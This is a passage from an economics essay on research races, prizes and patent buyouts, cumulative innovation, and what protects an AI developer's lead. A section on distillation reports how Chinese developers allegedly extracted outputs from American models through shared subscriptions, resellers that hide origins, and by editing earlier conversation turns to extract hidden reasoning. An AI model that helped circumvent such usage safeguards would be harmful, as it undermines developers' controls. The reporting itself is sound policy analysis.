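That split was typical, as losing papers received 21% fewer citations on average, or about 44% of the pair's total. Losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, but their papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and the choice of journal accounts for most of the difference in citations. The losing scientists' later papers also received 20% fewer citations, and those by novices received 34% fewer.

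Reputation also affected the split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, but when the obscure laboratory won, it received 46%, less than the laboratory it had beaten.

Better teams might win more often, which would make the penalty for losing look larger than it is. Hill and Stein found that race outcomes were hard to predict from the teams' characteristics, and they adjusted for the differences they could observe. A more important limit is that both teams in these races had finished their work. Teams that lost at an earlier stage took 1.4 years longer to deposit their structures, and often added further results to make the paper worth publishing. The split of credit may also differ in other fields. A second experiment confirms the first, but a second proof of a theorem adds less, so credit in mathematics may be closer to winner-take-all.

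Scientists expect much worse outcomes from research races than they actually get. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. They also expected to lose 59% of the citations if they were beaten. People respond to the reward they expect, so these scientists may race almost as hard as they would if the winner took everything. Publishing the true figures might calm them at almost no cost.

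Some journals will still consider a paper for a limited time after a rival has published the same result. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* supports this policy with a simulation of competing researchers. Rewarding the first to publish led researchers to run smaller and less reliable studies, while giving more credit to second-place results weakened that tendency. Making studies harder to start had the same effect. Automated research makes them easier to start, which strengthens the case for giving credit to second place.

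### Prizes and patent buyouts

A prize can pay the inventor without raising the price of the product. In the straight-line example, the invention is worth $150 million to society under monopoly and $200 million if sold at the cost of production. If the government buys the patent for $100 million and lets anyone make the product, the inventor earns the same as before and society gains $50 million, minus the harm done by the taxes. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, that harm is $30 million, and society still gains $20 million.

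The government has to know that the patent is worth $100 million, and the inventor has an incentive to exaggerate. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed estimating a patent's value through an auction. Firms would bid for the patent, and the government would pay the inventor a price calculated from the bids, then usually release the invention to everyone. It would sell a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder, so that firms would have a reason to bid what they thought a patent was worth.

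A buyout pays what the invention is worth, so cheaper research still draws more firms into the race. A sponsor who announces a prize in advance can set it closer to the cost of the research, but any estimate of that cost soon goes out of date when AI is improving quickly.

One answer is to announce a small prize that grows until somebody wins it. Suppose an invention would cost $40 million to make today, and the cost halves every year. The sponsor offers $2 million and adds $1 million a month. After about 15 months, the prize covers the cost, at around $17 million. The sponsor does not need to know the cost, and firms that wait for a larger prize risk losing it to a competitor. Waiting saves $23 million of research but delays the invention by 15 months, so it is the better choice if the invention is worth less than about $18 million a year to society. For anything more valuable, such as a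 vaccine during an epidemic, the sponsor should offer $40 million immediately.

Several firms might still start work as soon as the prize covers their costs. The sponsor could avoid this by asking for bids and hiring the cheapest firm, or two firms with different approaches if success is uncertain. The sponsor would then pay for some failures, which it would not do with a prize.

The evidence on splitting a prize is mixed. In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons ran a contest with a large life sciences company. A single prize for the winner produced significantly more novel ideas than the same sum shared among the ten best entries. The choice of scheme affected teams more than individuals. Drugov and Ryvkin's *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite in some fields. In their model, a single prize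 gets the most effort out of contestants when luck varies within ordinary limits. When rare, enormous strokes of luck decide who comes first, a little more effort hardly changes anyone's chance of winning, and sharing the prize works better. The experiment measured novelty and the model concerns effort, so both could be right about the same contest.

Prizes also require a sponsor who can describe the target and check the result. That is easy for a mathematical proof or a faster algorithm, the kind of problem where automated research has cut costs most. A new medicine needs two payments, because the cost of finding a compound is falling quickly and the cost of testing it is not. The sponsor could offer a growing prize for a compound that passes specified laboratory tests, then pay for the trials at their actual cost.

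## Inventions that build on earlier inventions

A prize for a new compound pays for a single result, but many inventions matter mostly because of what other people build on them. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) gives the example of spreadsheets, where Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc and Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus. Economists call this cumulative innovation, and it makes rewards harder to set because the first inventor and the improver both have a claim on the same profits. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Scotchmer, 1991) argues that early inventors should earn something for everything their work makes possible. But whatever improvers pay them makes improving less attractive.

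Suppose an invention costs $50 million and earns only $30 million by itself, but makes possible an improvement that costs $20 million and earns $60 million. Together they earn $20 million more than they cost. If the improver pays the first inventor nothing, the first inventor loses $20 million, so neither invention gets made. If the first inventor can take all the revenue from the improvement, the improver won't spend $20 million to develop it. Any licence fee between $20 million and $40 million makes both inventions worthwhile.

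The timing of the deal also matters. If the improvement costs $35 million, a fee of $20 million to $25 million still works for both sides, as long as they agree on it in advance. An improver that spends the $35 million before asking for a licence is in a weak bargaining position. An even split of the $60 million would leave it with $30 million, less than it spent, so a firm that foresees this will not start.

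In a 1995 model by Scotchmer and Jerry Green, which Maurer (2017) discusses, later inventors can also take customers from the first inventor. Broader patents and agreements between the firms can reduce this loss. But the first inventor normally cannot collect all the profit its invention made possible, so Green and Scotchmer conclude that patents should last longer when different firms make the successive inventions than when one firm makes them all.

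### When the two sides cannot agree

Galasso and Schankerman (2014) use a small model in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* to show when a patent blocks later work and when it helps. One firm owns the original invention, and two others could each develop the same improvement. The owner doesn't know what the improvement is worth and can make only one offer, to one of the two firms.

Suppose an improvement costs $10 million to develop and is equally likely to be worth $18 million or $12 million. The developer can pay a licence fee of $2 million in either case without losing money, but can pay $8 million only if the improvement is worth $18 million. The earlier invention's owner expects $4 million from the higher fee and $2 million from the lower one, so it asks for $8 million, and the half of improvements worth $12 million are never made.

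Without a patent on the original, neither firm needs a licence, but each worries that the other will develop the improvement too, and half a chance at $18 million doesn't cover the $10 million cost. In the model, each firm therefore holds back some of the time, and at least one goes ahead in 77% of cases, which is better than the 50% under the patent.

The ranking reverses if only one improvement in ten is worth $18 million. The owner then does best by asking for $2 million, and every improvement gets made, compared with 60% without a patent. The patent helps because its owner picks one developer, so neither firm risks duplicating the other's work. The legal scholar Edmund Kitch made this argument in 1977, and the title of Duffy's article on patent races refers to it as the "prospect theory."

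### When copying helps the inventor

Bessen and Maskin go further and show that an inventor can gain from being copied. Their result requires innovation to be sequential, meaning that each invention depends on the one before, and complementary, meaning that rivals follow different lines of research and are more likely to succeed together than either would be alone.

An inventor can earn more when a rival copies its products if the rival also tries to invent the next one. Suppose each product earns $100 million for a firm that has the market to itself and makes one further product possible. Each firm can make one attempt at the next product, which costs $5 million and has a 60% chance of success, and invention stops when no attempt succeeds. A firm working alone can expect a total of 2.5 products and a profit of about $238 million, excluding the cost of the first product. If a rival copies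 each product and makes its own independent attempt at the next, the chance that at least one firm succeeds is 84%, and the expected total rises to 6.25 products. If each firm earns $45 million on every product, the original inventor's expected profit is $250 million, slightly more than it would make alone, and buyers get more than twice as many products.

The inventor's gain from having a rival can easily disappear. If each firm makes $35 million per invention, the figure used earlier for two firms selling the same one, the inventor makes about $188 million in total and would rather keep the rival out, though buyers would still be better off with both. Bessen and Maskin assume that imitators sell their own variants, which keeps profits higher than exact copies would. They also assume that entry is costly or imitation takes time, because instant free copying would drive the inventor's revenue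 to zero. And if both firms take the same approach to the next product, the rival doesn't lengthen the line of products, and the inventor makes only $100 million.

Bessen and Maskin argue that, contrary to the usual view, a patent holder may fail to license a rival even when it would gain from the rival's research. The rival knows more about its own future profits than the patent holder does, so the holder may ask for too much. They point to oil, where the owners of neighbouring wells earn more if they run a field jointly but rarely agree to do so. In one case, joint agreements fully covered only 12 of 3,000 fields.

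Their evidence on software is weaker. American courts strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and the firms that acquired most of them then spent less on research relative to sales. That fits the theory, but large firms with fast-growing sales might have shown the same pattern under the old rules.

### How the next improvement ends a patent's value

The formula for the best patent term used T, the years before an invention goes out of date. In cumulative fields, T usually depends on how soon someone else improves the product. *Patent Breadth, Patent Life, and the Pace of Technological Progress* (O'Donoghue, Scotchmer and Thisse, 1998) defines effective patent life as the time until a patent expires or a better product that does not infringe it takes over the market. The paper also distinguishes lagging breadth, which protects against imitations, from leading breadth, which protects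 against improved versions.

Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and a million customers will each pay $10 a year more for every new version than for the one before. Competition drives the price of older versions to zero, so the owner of the patent on the newest version can charge $10 and earns $10 million a year until the next one arrives. The patent earns $80 million if improvements arrive every eight years and $10 million if they arrive every year, and a longer patent term would not change either amount.

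Leading breadth does change them. If each patent also covers the next seven versions, whoever sells the newest one needs licences from the owners of the previous seven. The best version outside this group is eight steps behind, so the group can charge $80. Shared equally, that pays each owner $10 million a year for eight years when improvements arrive annually, or $80 million again. With term t, k later improvements covered, and g years between improvements,

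effective patent life = min(t, (k + 1) × g)

The table gives what each patent earns.

| Patent | Improvements every 8 years | Improvements every year |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year term, no later versions covered | $80 million | $10 million |
| 40-year term, no later versions covered | $80 million | $10 million |
| 20-year term, next seven versions covered | $200 million | $80 million |
| 40-year term, next seven versions covered | $400 million | $80 million |

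When improvements come every year, a 20-year patent term matters only if the patent covers at least the next 19 versions. The three economists' earlier working paper, *Patent Breadth, Patent Life and the Pace of Technological Improvement* (1995), concluded that protection against imitation is not enough when ideas for improvements come often. It also found that short, very broad patents spread new products better than long, narrow ones but lead to higher research costs.

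The extra reward in the table comes from customers, who pay $80 instead of $10, and each new inventor has to make seven deals before selling anything. Leading breadth also seems unnecessary where improvements arrive often because research is automated. If a new version used to cost $40 million and now costs $4 million, the $10 million from a narrow patent covers it. The case for leading breadth is strongest where improvements come quickly but remain expensive.

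*Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect* (Parra, 2019) shows that making improvers pay can also slow them down. Suppose the current product earns $10 million a year and a better one would earn $12 million. A newcomer would gain the whole $12 million, but the current owner would gain only $2 million, because the better product would replace its own. Newcomers therefore normally have more reason to try. If a broad patent obliges the newcomer to compensate the owner for the lost $10 million, the newcomer's gain also shrinks to $2 million. In Parra's model, newcomers facing strong protection invest less than the leader throughout the patent's life. Research picks up as the expiry date approaches, and too much protection slows innovation overall.

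### Evidence from an appeals court

In theory, then, patents could help later inventors, hinder them or make no difference. Comparing patented inventions with unpatented ones is misleading because inventors patent their most promising work, which would attract more follow-on research even without patents.

Galasso and Schankerman avoided this problem by studying the Federal Circuit, the American court that hears patent appeals. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random. The judge most lenient towards patent owners voted to invalidate in 24% of cases and the strictest in 76%, so whether a patent survives depends partly on chance. They used this randomness to estimate the effect of losing a patent across 1,357 decisions made between 1982 and 2008. They measured follow-on work by counting citations in later patents, because applicants must cite relevant earlier patents even after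 a court has invalidated them.

Invalidating a patent in court raised other firms' citations to it by about 50% over the next five years. A simple comparison of surviving and invalidated patents shows no such gap, perhaps because owners fight hardest for their most promising technologies. Citations didn't change for the first two years after a ruling, which suggests that the rulings removed a barrier, since publicity from the case should have raised citations at once. Rulings on patents more than 15 years old, which had little time left to block anyone, had no effect.

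Invalidation had close to zero effect on citations for most patents, but a large effect in fields where products combine many patented parts and ownership is scattered. Using those two features, Galasso and Schankerman estimate that invalidation raised citations by 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology, 203% in electronics and 178% in computers and communications. They find essentially no effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical engineering. The electronics estimate is the least reliable because the effect is not statistically significant when they analyse that field separately.

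Almost all of the increase came from small firms building on the patents of large ones. When a firm with more than 102 recent patents lost a case, citations from firms with about five or fewer rose by roughly 520%. The effect was not significant for any other combination of firm sizes.

Citations are an imperfect measure, since a patent may cite another without building on it. The economists therefore also counted requests to sell new medical devices and clinical trials of related drugs. Invalidating a patent increased the number of device requests but did not significantly change the number of trials, which matches the citation results.

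Patents that reach this court are unusually valuable and probably offer more to build on than most, so the average effect across all patents should be smaller. The study also examines only the loss of patent rights on inventions that already exist, so it does not measure how many inventions would have been made if inventors had expected no patent.

### Evidence from the human genome

Genes allow a more direct test, because each is a separate starting point for research and databases record what scientists did with it. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used the race between the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera, which published a draft genome in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. Until the public project sequenced a gene, Celera charged substantial fees for its data on that gene and required firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery.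 These rights rested on contracts instead of patents. The public project had sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003.

Celera held 1,682 genes in this way, about 6% of the total. By 2009 they had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the other genes. Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so Williams tested whether research on a gene increased once it became free, and whether genes that stayed under contract for longer attracted less work. Among Celera's genes, signs of a gene's likely value did not predict when the public project reached it. Williams estimates that Celera's contracts reduced research and product development by 20 to 30%.

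Celera's rights lasted two years at most, and everyone knew they would lapse, yet they left a gap that was still visible in 2009. Even so, Celera's entry may have been beneficial overall. After the company appeared in 1998, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and earlier access to the other genes could outweigh the loss on the 6% that Celera's rights covered. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment might have kept the benefit of Celera's entry without the restrictions.

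Gene patents, by contrast, seem to have had no important effect, on average, on the research that followed. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would again mislead. The researchers instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in failed ones, and then used the fact that some patent examiners grant patents more readily than others. Both methods support the finding of no important effect.

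### Why the results differ

The court study and the gene-patent study conflict less than they appear to. Galasso and Schankerman also find no effect for most patents. The 50% effect they report comes from a small group, apparently patents that were legally stronger than they looked. An average effect close to zero across all gene patents is compatible with a few of them blocking a great deal of later work.

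The difference between Celera's genes and patented genes is harder to explain, since the same economist worked on both studies and the subject matter is nearly identical. The most likely reason is the type of right. Firms had to accept Celera's terms to use its data at all, and those terms covered any product that came out of it. Anyone can read a patented sequence, so a researcher can start work and deal with a licence later, if the owner ever asks for one. Patents may also be easier to work with because firms have long experience of licensing them.

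Differences in how concentrated patent ownership is explain much of the variation between fields. Galasso and Schankerman split their patents at the median by the four largest owners' share of recent patenting in the field. The effect was large where that share was lower, and small and insignificant where it was higher. A drug typically depends on a handful of patents, so a follower needs few agreements. A computer or a medical instrument combines many parts, and the owner of a patent on any one of them can hold up the product.

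Small firms do badly in these negotiations partly because they have few patents to trade, whereas two large electronics companies can threaten to sue each other and then settle by licensing all their patents to each other. This difference would explain why the effect appears only when small followers face large owners.

### Overlapping patents when research is cheap

Automated research has cut the cost of inventing most in software, one of the fields where the court study found blocking, and least in drugs, where the study found none. Automated research could also make blocking worse. An invention that combines published components, as the stronger TasteVal submissions mostly did, can be blocked by a patent on any component it uses, and cheap search will lead to more of these patents.

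If a product needs licences from ten owners and each negotiation has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 60%. With 50 owners, the chance that all succeed falls to 8%.

Even when every patent owner agrees to license, the combined royalties can be too high, because each owner sets its royalty without regard to the others. Economists call this royalty stacking. Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and a single owner of all the patents would charge a royalty that brings in $100 million and reaches half the potential customers. If ten owners each set a royalty separately, the total rises so high that the product reaches only 9% of potential customers and brings in $33 million in total. Each owner would earn three times as much if they pooled their patents and charged one price, and buyers would pay less.

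Cheap research also weakens each patent, because a firm that can invent around a patent for $500,000 will not pay more than that for a licence. If this holds for all ten patents, the licences cost at most $5 million in total, and nearly all the customers can afford the product. Overlapping patents do much less harm when they cover alternative routes to the same result than when a product needs all of them. AI should turn some necessary patents into alternatives, mostly in software. But it will not help against a claim broad enough to cover every route, which is a reason to be careful about broadening software patents, even though Gallini's model of costly imitation supports broad patents.

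AI agents could also make negotiating cheaper by searching for the relevant patents, contacting the owners and drafting the agreements. If they raised the chance of success in each negotiation from 95% to 99%, a product that needed 50 licences would again have a 60% chance of getting them all. However, in Galasso and Schankerman's model the deal fails because the owner doesn't know what the improvement is worth, and faster paperwork doesn't change that. An owner who knew would ask for $8 million or $2 million accordingly, and every improvement would get made. The improver could explain its plans to the owner, but this is riskier when the owner can set its own AI system to work on the same idea the same day.

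More small firms will probably be in this position, since renting a model lets a company with few patents do research that used to need a large laboratory. Some may build up patents to trade. At $10,000 an application, 100 patents would cost about $1 million, but large companies can expand their collections just as easily.

Automated research may also weaken Bessen and Maskin's argument for letting rivals copy, which depends on rivals having ideas that the inventor lacks. Firms that rent the same model may not have such ideas. King suggests that thousands of AI scientists could work together on a single problem, which would let one company pursue many approaches at once. In the earlier example, an inventor who ran both independent approaches itself would have the 84% chance of success and the whole market, and make about $560 million instead of $250 million. Buyers would get the same number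 of products, but at monopoly prices. Rivals would still be useful if their data or experiments led them to try approaches that the inventor's agents would not.

Galasso and Schankerman recommend policies that make licensing easier in the fields where it fails, and leave patents alone elsewhere. Patent pools with a published price are one way to do this, especially if small firms with no patents to contribute can license at that price. But patent policy doesn't affect contractual restrictions like the ones Celera used. A company that predicts a million new materials with AI could sell access to the list on similar terms without patenting any of them. AI developers also use contracts to limit what customers may build with their models.

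## What protects an AI developer's lead

One argument for weakening exclusive rights in AI has three premises:

1. Exclusivity rules enlarge the reward for being first in AI.
2. A larger reward makes developers go faster.
3. Going faster costs safety.

If all three premises hold, weaker exclusivity would slow the race among AI developers. The first premise is easy to accept for drugs, where losing a patent can cost a firm most of its sales. For AI developers, it depends on how much the law does to stop competitors from matching their models.

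### Patents held in reserve

The leading developers hold patents. OpenAI was known for relying on trade secrets, but according to IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), eleven of its patents and applications had been published by August of that year, and the company was seeking unusually quick grants. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) lists 61 patents for Anthropic in September 2025. Both counts were already out of date because of the 18-month delay before applications are published.

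Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the company obtained an American patent on it in 2019. The patent did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from building their businesses on transformers. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite the two companies' success against Google as evidence that newcomers can still overtake an established company in AI.

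In October 2024 OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), the pledge doesn't cover anyone who brings a claim against the company, helps someone else do so, or engages "in activities that harm us or our users". MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) argues that these exceptions are so broad that they leave little of the promise. For example, a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers arguably harms it. Crouch (2024) compares the pledge with the one Elon Musk made for Tesla's patents in 2014, and suspects that OpenAI's is mostly public relations. According to *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a legal analysis, the pledge is also hard for others to rely on because it has no clear time limit.

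Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) read OpenAI's patent pledge as preparation for lawsuits from competitors and from patent-assertion entities, firms that buy patents to collect licence fees or damages. If a competitor sues, OpenAI can sue back over its own patents. This threat doesn't work against a patent-assertion entity, which sells nothing that could infringe. Patents used this way help a developer keep selling its own models, but they do not stop others from building models that are just as good.

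### Secrecy, computing and customers

In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh notes that despite the pledge, OpenAI can still enforce its copyright and trade secrets, along with its terms of service, which are a contract. Secrecy suits training methods because competitors cannot see them from outside. Anthropic's redactions in METR's study also served to keep information from competitors.

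Computing capacity is harder to copy than a method. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public and puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. At the $10,000 per application used earlier, 61 patents would have cost about $600,000. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic also needs the computing to serve its customers. But a company that expected patents to protect its lead would surely spend more on them.

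Existing customers offer less protection, since many can switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That was slow growth for the industry, and Mowshowitz links it to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's, though seasonal effects may also have contributed.

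Companies will compete to build the most capable model even when they give it away, as China's developers show. Knowledge Atlas, also known as Zhipu or Z.AI, told investors in its 2025 results that a model's commercial value equals the "upper bound" of its intelligence multiplied by how much customers use it. On this view, the most capable model can command the highest price. Yet the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its GLM models, so anyone can run a copy.

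Chinese developers that release open-weight models get part of their reward from sources that American patent law does not affect. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes these releases as a deliberate, state-funded Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. The committee adds that Chinese developers have now begun to charge for what they built this way.

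### How long a lead lasts

Goldstein and Salib argue that open-weight developers regularly match the best closed models about six months later, and they give two reasons. First, the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so a model that cost $100 million would cost about $35 million a year later. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power. If doubling performance takes 1,000 times the computing power, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power reaches 79% of the leader's performance.

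Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3. In late 2024, the Chinese company reported that it had trained the model for just over $5 million. V3 far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million and led the field in 2023. The $5 million excludes the cost of earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib argue that anybody can now repeat the training without paying for that research again.

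A model that is nearly as good may still be worth much less. If one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 95%, the first completes a 20-step job without a mistake 82% of the time and the second only 36%. So customers who give AI long jobs have good reason to pay for the leading model.

The six-month figure may be out of date, because the article Goldstein and Salib cite for it is from November 2024. More recent statements also describe a narrow gap. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the performance of Chinese open-weight models "near-frontier", and in July Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The committee and Anthropic were both arguing for tougher measures against China, which gave them a reason to stress how close the competition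 was.

Comparisons of released models can also understate a developer's lead. A follower that matches last spring's public model has not matched the internal model that produced OpenAI's mathematical results.

Even a six-month lag before competitors match a model can greatly increase its developer's profits. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $250 million a month above its running costs until a competitor matches it, after which competition removes the profit. With a six-month lag, the developer earns $1.5 billion, for a net profit of $500 million. With a three-month lag, it earns $750 million, for a net loss of $250 million. In reality, the developer would keep some customers and some profit, but prices do fall quickly. OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of input to its o3 model in 2025, and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5, a few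 months later.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another, can shorten the lag. A developer sends a stronger model many difficult questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The most valuable answers include the reasoning that led to them, because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. Companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, which is an accepted practice.

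When a follower distills a leader's model, the answers it buys cost little compared with the research behind them. At $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000. The follower still has to pay for the computing to train its own model, so distillation saves mainly on research and on the human experts who would otherwise write training examples.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the developers used several cloud providers at once, shared premium subscriptions, and went through grey-market resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from.

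The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it greatly shortened their development time. They also name V3 as one of the models that DeepSeek trained with distillation, which complicates Goldstein and Salib's best example. If V3 was cheap partly because it learned from American models, its cost reflects what it takes to follow a leader when distillation is possible. Following without distillation might cost much more.

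Nobody has published an estimate of how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures, which cover campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, measure this. Training costs would keep falling without distillation, so a complete ban would lengthen Chinese laboratories' lag but not make it permanent.

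### What the terms of use can stop

The big American developers' terms of use forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model. If a customer breaks these terms, the developer can sue for breach of contract or close the account. These threats probably deter an American start-up with a reputation and money to lose. They do much less to deter a company in China that buys access through a reseller, because the developer has to identify the customer before suing and would then struggle to collect damages there.

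Some followers may never have agreed to a developer's terms, which bind only those who did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct extraction may be fairly simple to stop, but that developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

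Other laws fill few of these gaps. American copyright does not protect text without a human author, and OpenAI's terms give customers any rights that exist in the answers they receive. Answers sold to any customer are hardly trade secrets, though reasoning that the developer keeps hidden might be. Patents don't help either, because a competitor who queries a model is not using the patented method that trained it.

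In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) objects that Washington treats American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, but calls it an attack when Chinese companies train on American models' answers, a practice known as distillation. The cases differ in that distillers had usually agreed not to do this, or used false accounts to get around the restriction, and they build a direct substitute for the product they copy. Writers could fairly reply that AI systems compete with their writing too.

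Technical barriers have changed faster than the law, though each works only until someone finds a way around it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users in October from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. The company also strengthened the separation between its models.

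Governments have mostly debated measures to protect developers' leads rather than adopting them. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how the release of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 in summer 2026 forced a year of postponed policy arguments into a few days. Some US officials wanted to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling to them. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the US government had not done so, and China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. A bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had not passed by mid-November.

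Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports the bill, arguing that a longer American lead would leave more time to develop models safely. This reverses the three-premise argument. Stronger exclusivity would still raise the reward for being first, as in the first premise, but a leader with no close rivals might use the lead to be careful.

### When AI builds the next AI

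All of this assumes that a follower can keep up at roughly the same distance. Automated research could change that, because a developer with a better model can use it to do better research. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates what happens to an early lead in artificial general intelligence. Either technology spreads and the followers catch up, or feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance.

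A simplified version shows why the threshold matters. Let f be the percentage by which feedback widens the gap each month, and d the percentage by which copying and ordinary diffusion narrow it:

next month's gap = this month's gap × (1 + f − d)

If f is 5% and d is 8%, the gap halves in about two years; if the figures are swapped, it doubles in that time. If f stays at 5% but a successful campaign against distillation cuts d from 8% to 4%, the gap grows by about a quarter in two years instead of halving. When f and d are close, a rule about copying can therefore determine whether the gap grows or shrinks.

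RAND finds that a lead can compound even if AI does not improve itself. Customers' use of a model can produce data that improves the next one, and profits can pay for more computing than a follower can afford. Goldstein and Salib doubt the data advantage, arguing that user data matters less now that developers improve models largely by letting them practise in virtual environments that engineers build. Their argument is persuasive for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but less so for work such as legal advice, where a customer's corrections may be the best evidence of what a good answer looks like.

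The opposite view is that automated research helps the follower most. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on each new model and uses each one to build the next. A follower that waits and rents the third model can use it to build a fourth without paying the $15 billion that the first three cost. This works only if the leader sells access to its best model, the leader's safeguards fail to stop the follower, and the follower has enough computing power to run the research.

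The leader can block the follower by keeping its best model internal and selling a weaker one, but the internal model earns nothing directly. At the $250 million a month in the earlier example, holding a model back for six months costs $1.5 billion, which is worthwhile only if the model speeds up research enough to make up the loss. The lead therefore compounds only if feedback from automated research is strong, the leader has enough money or patient enough investors to do without the sales, and secrecy holds, since stolen weights would end the lead at once.

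It is unclear from the evidence on feedback which side of the threshold the industry is on. A speed-up of 1.1 times, the low end of METR's estimate for Anthropic, would hardly widen a gap. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If feedback is as strong as that plan assumes, the first company to close the loop would gain a lead that doesn't depend on patent law.

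### Patents and national leadership

Some patent lawyers think all this underrates patents. Quinn (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Runs Through the Patent System* that patent policy cannot be an afterthought if America wants to lead in AI. This view is strongest for chips and the machines that make them. They take years to develop and stay useful far longer than a language model, so patents can protect them for much of their commercial life. Start-ups can also use patents to attract investors, and inventors who can't get a patent have more reason to keep their methods secret, so fewer people can build on them.

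These are good reasons to care about patents on hardware, since the supply of computing affects the race between AI developers. They are much weaker reasons to care about patents on models. An American patent applies only in the United States, so a Chinese company can use the patented training method in China. American law forbids importing goods made abroad by a patented process, but a US appeals court ruled in 2003 that this covers only physical goods, not information, which probably excludes model weights. A patent on a model's design could be enforced against American businesses that run a Chinese model, but the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of this use is hard to track.

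Most patents would also come too late to protect one American developer's lead over another. A developer cannot sue for infringement until the patent office grants the patent, which usually takes about two years, and even the fast route aims for a decision within about one year. If a competitor catches up in six months, the patent will not have been granted yet.

For the developer in the earlier example, cutting the patent term from 20 years to ten or five would not change the $500 million profit. A different filing rule would have little effect, because it would only decide which company owned a patent that either would probably hold just for defence. A developer with better lawyers might gain some bargaining power in a dispute, but that would be worth much less than a month's lead.

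A very broad patent could protect a developer's lead. If Google's patent had covered every practical language model, and Google had enforced it from the start, the company might have collected a fee from the whole industry or shut out competitors. American courts make such patents hard to get. They refuse patents on abstract ideas, and in *Recentive v. Fox* in 2025, an appeals court rejected claims that only applied known machine-learning methods to new data. A law that reversed these decisions would raise the reward for being first far more than a longer patent term would, but only for inventions that every later model needs.

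Rules on copying matter much more. If the law allowed competitors to distil freely, and that cut the lag from six months to three, the developer's $500 million profit would become a $250 million loss. Export controls on chips could lengthen the lag. The first premise is therefore mostly false for patent terms and filing dates, but it may well be true for rules on distillation, trade secrets and access to computing.

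## Whether a bigger prize makes AI developers race harder

Nobody has measured whether a larger reward makes real AI developers go faster, or how much safety they give up when they do. The evidence consists of economic models, an estimate of over-investment and a laboratory game. In most of the models, the pressure to hurry depends more on the difference between winning and losing than on the total amount of money in the industry.

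### When a small lead decides the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, assumes a direct trade-off between speed and safety. Each team starts with some capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most capability left wins and builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.

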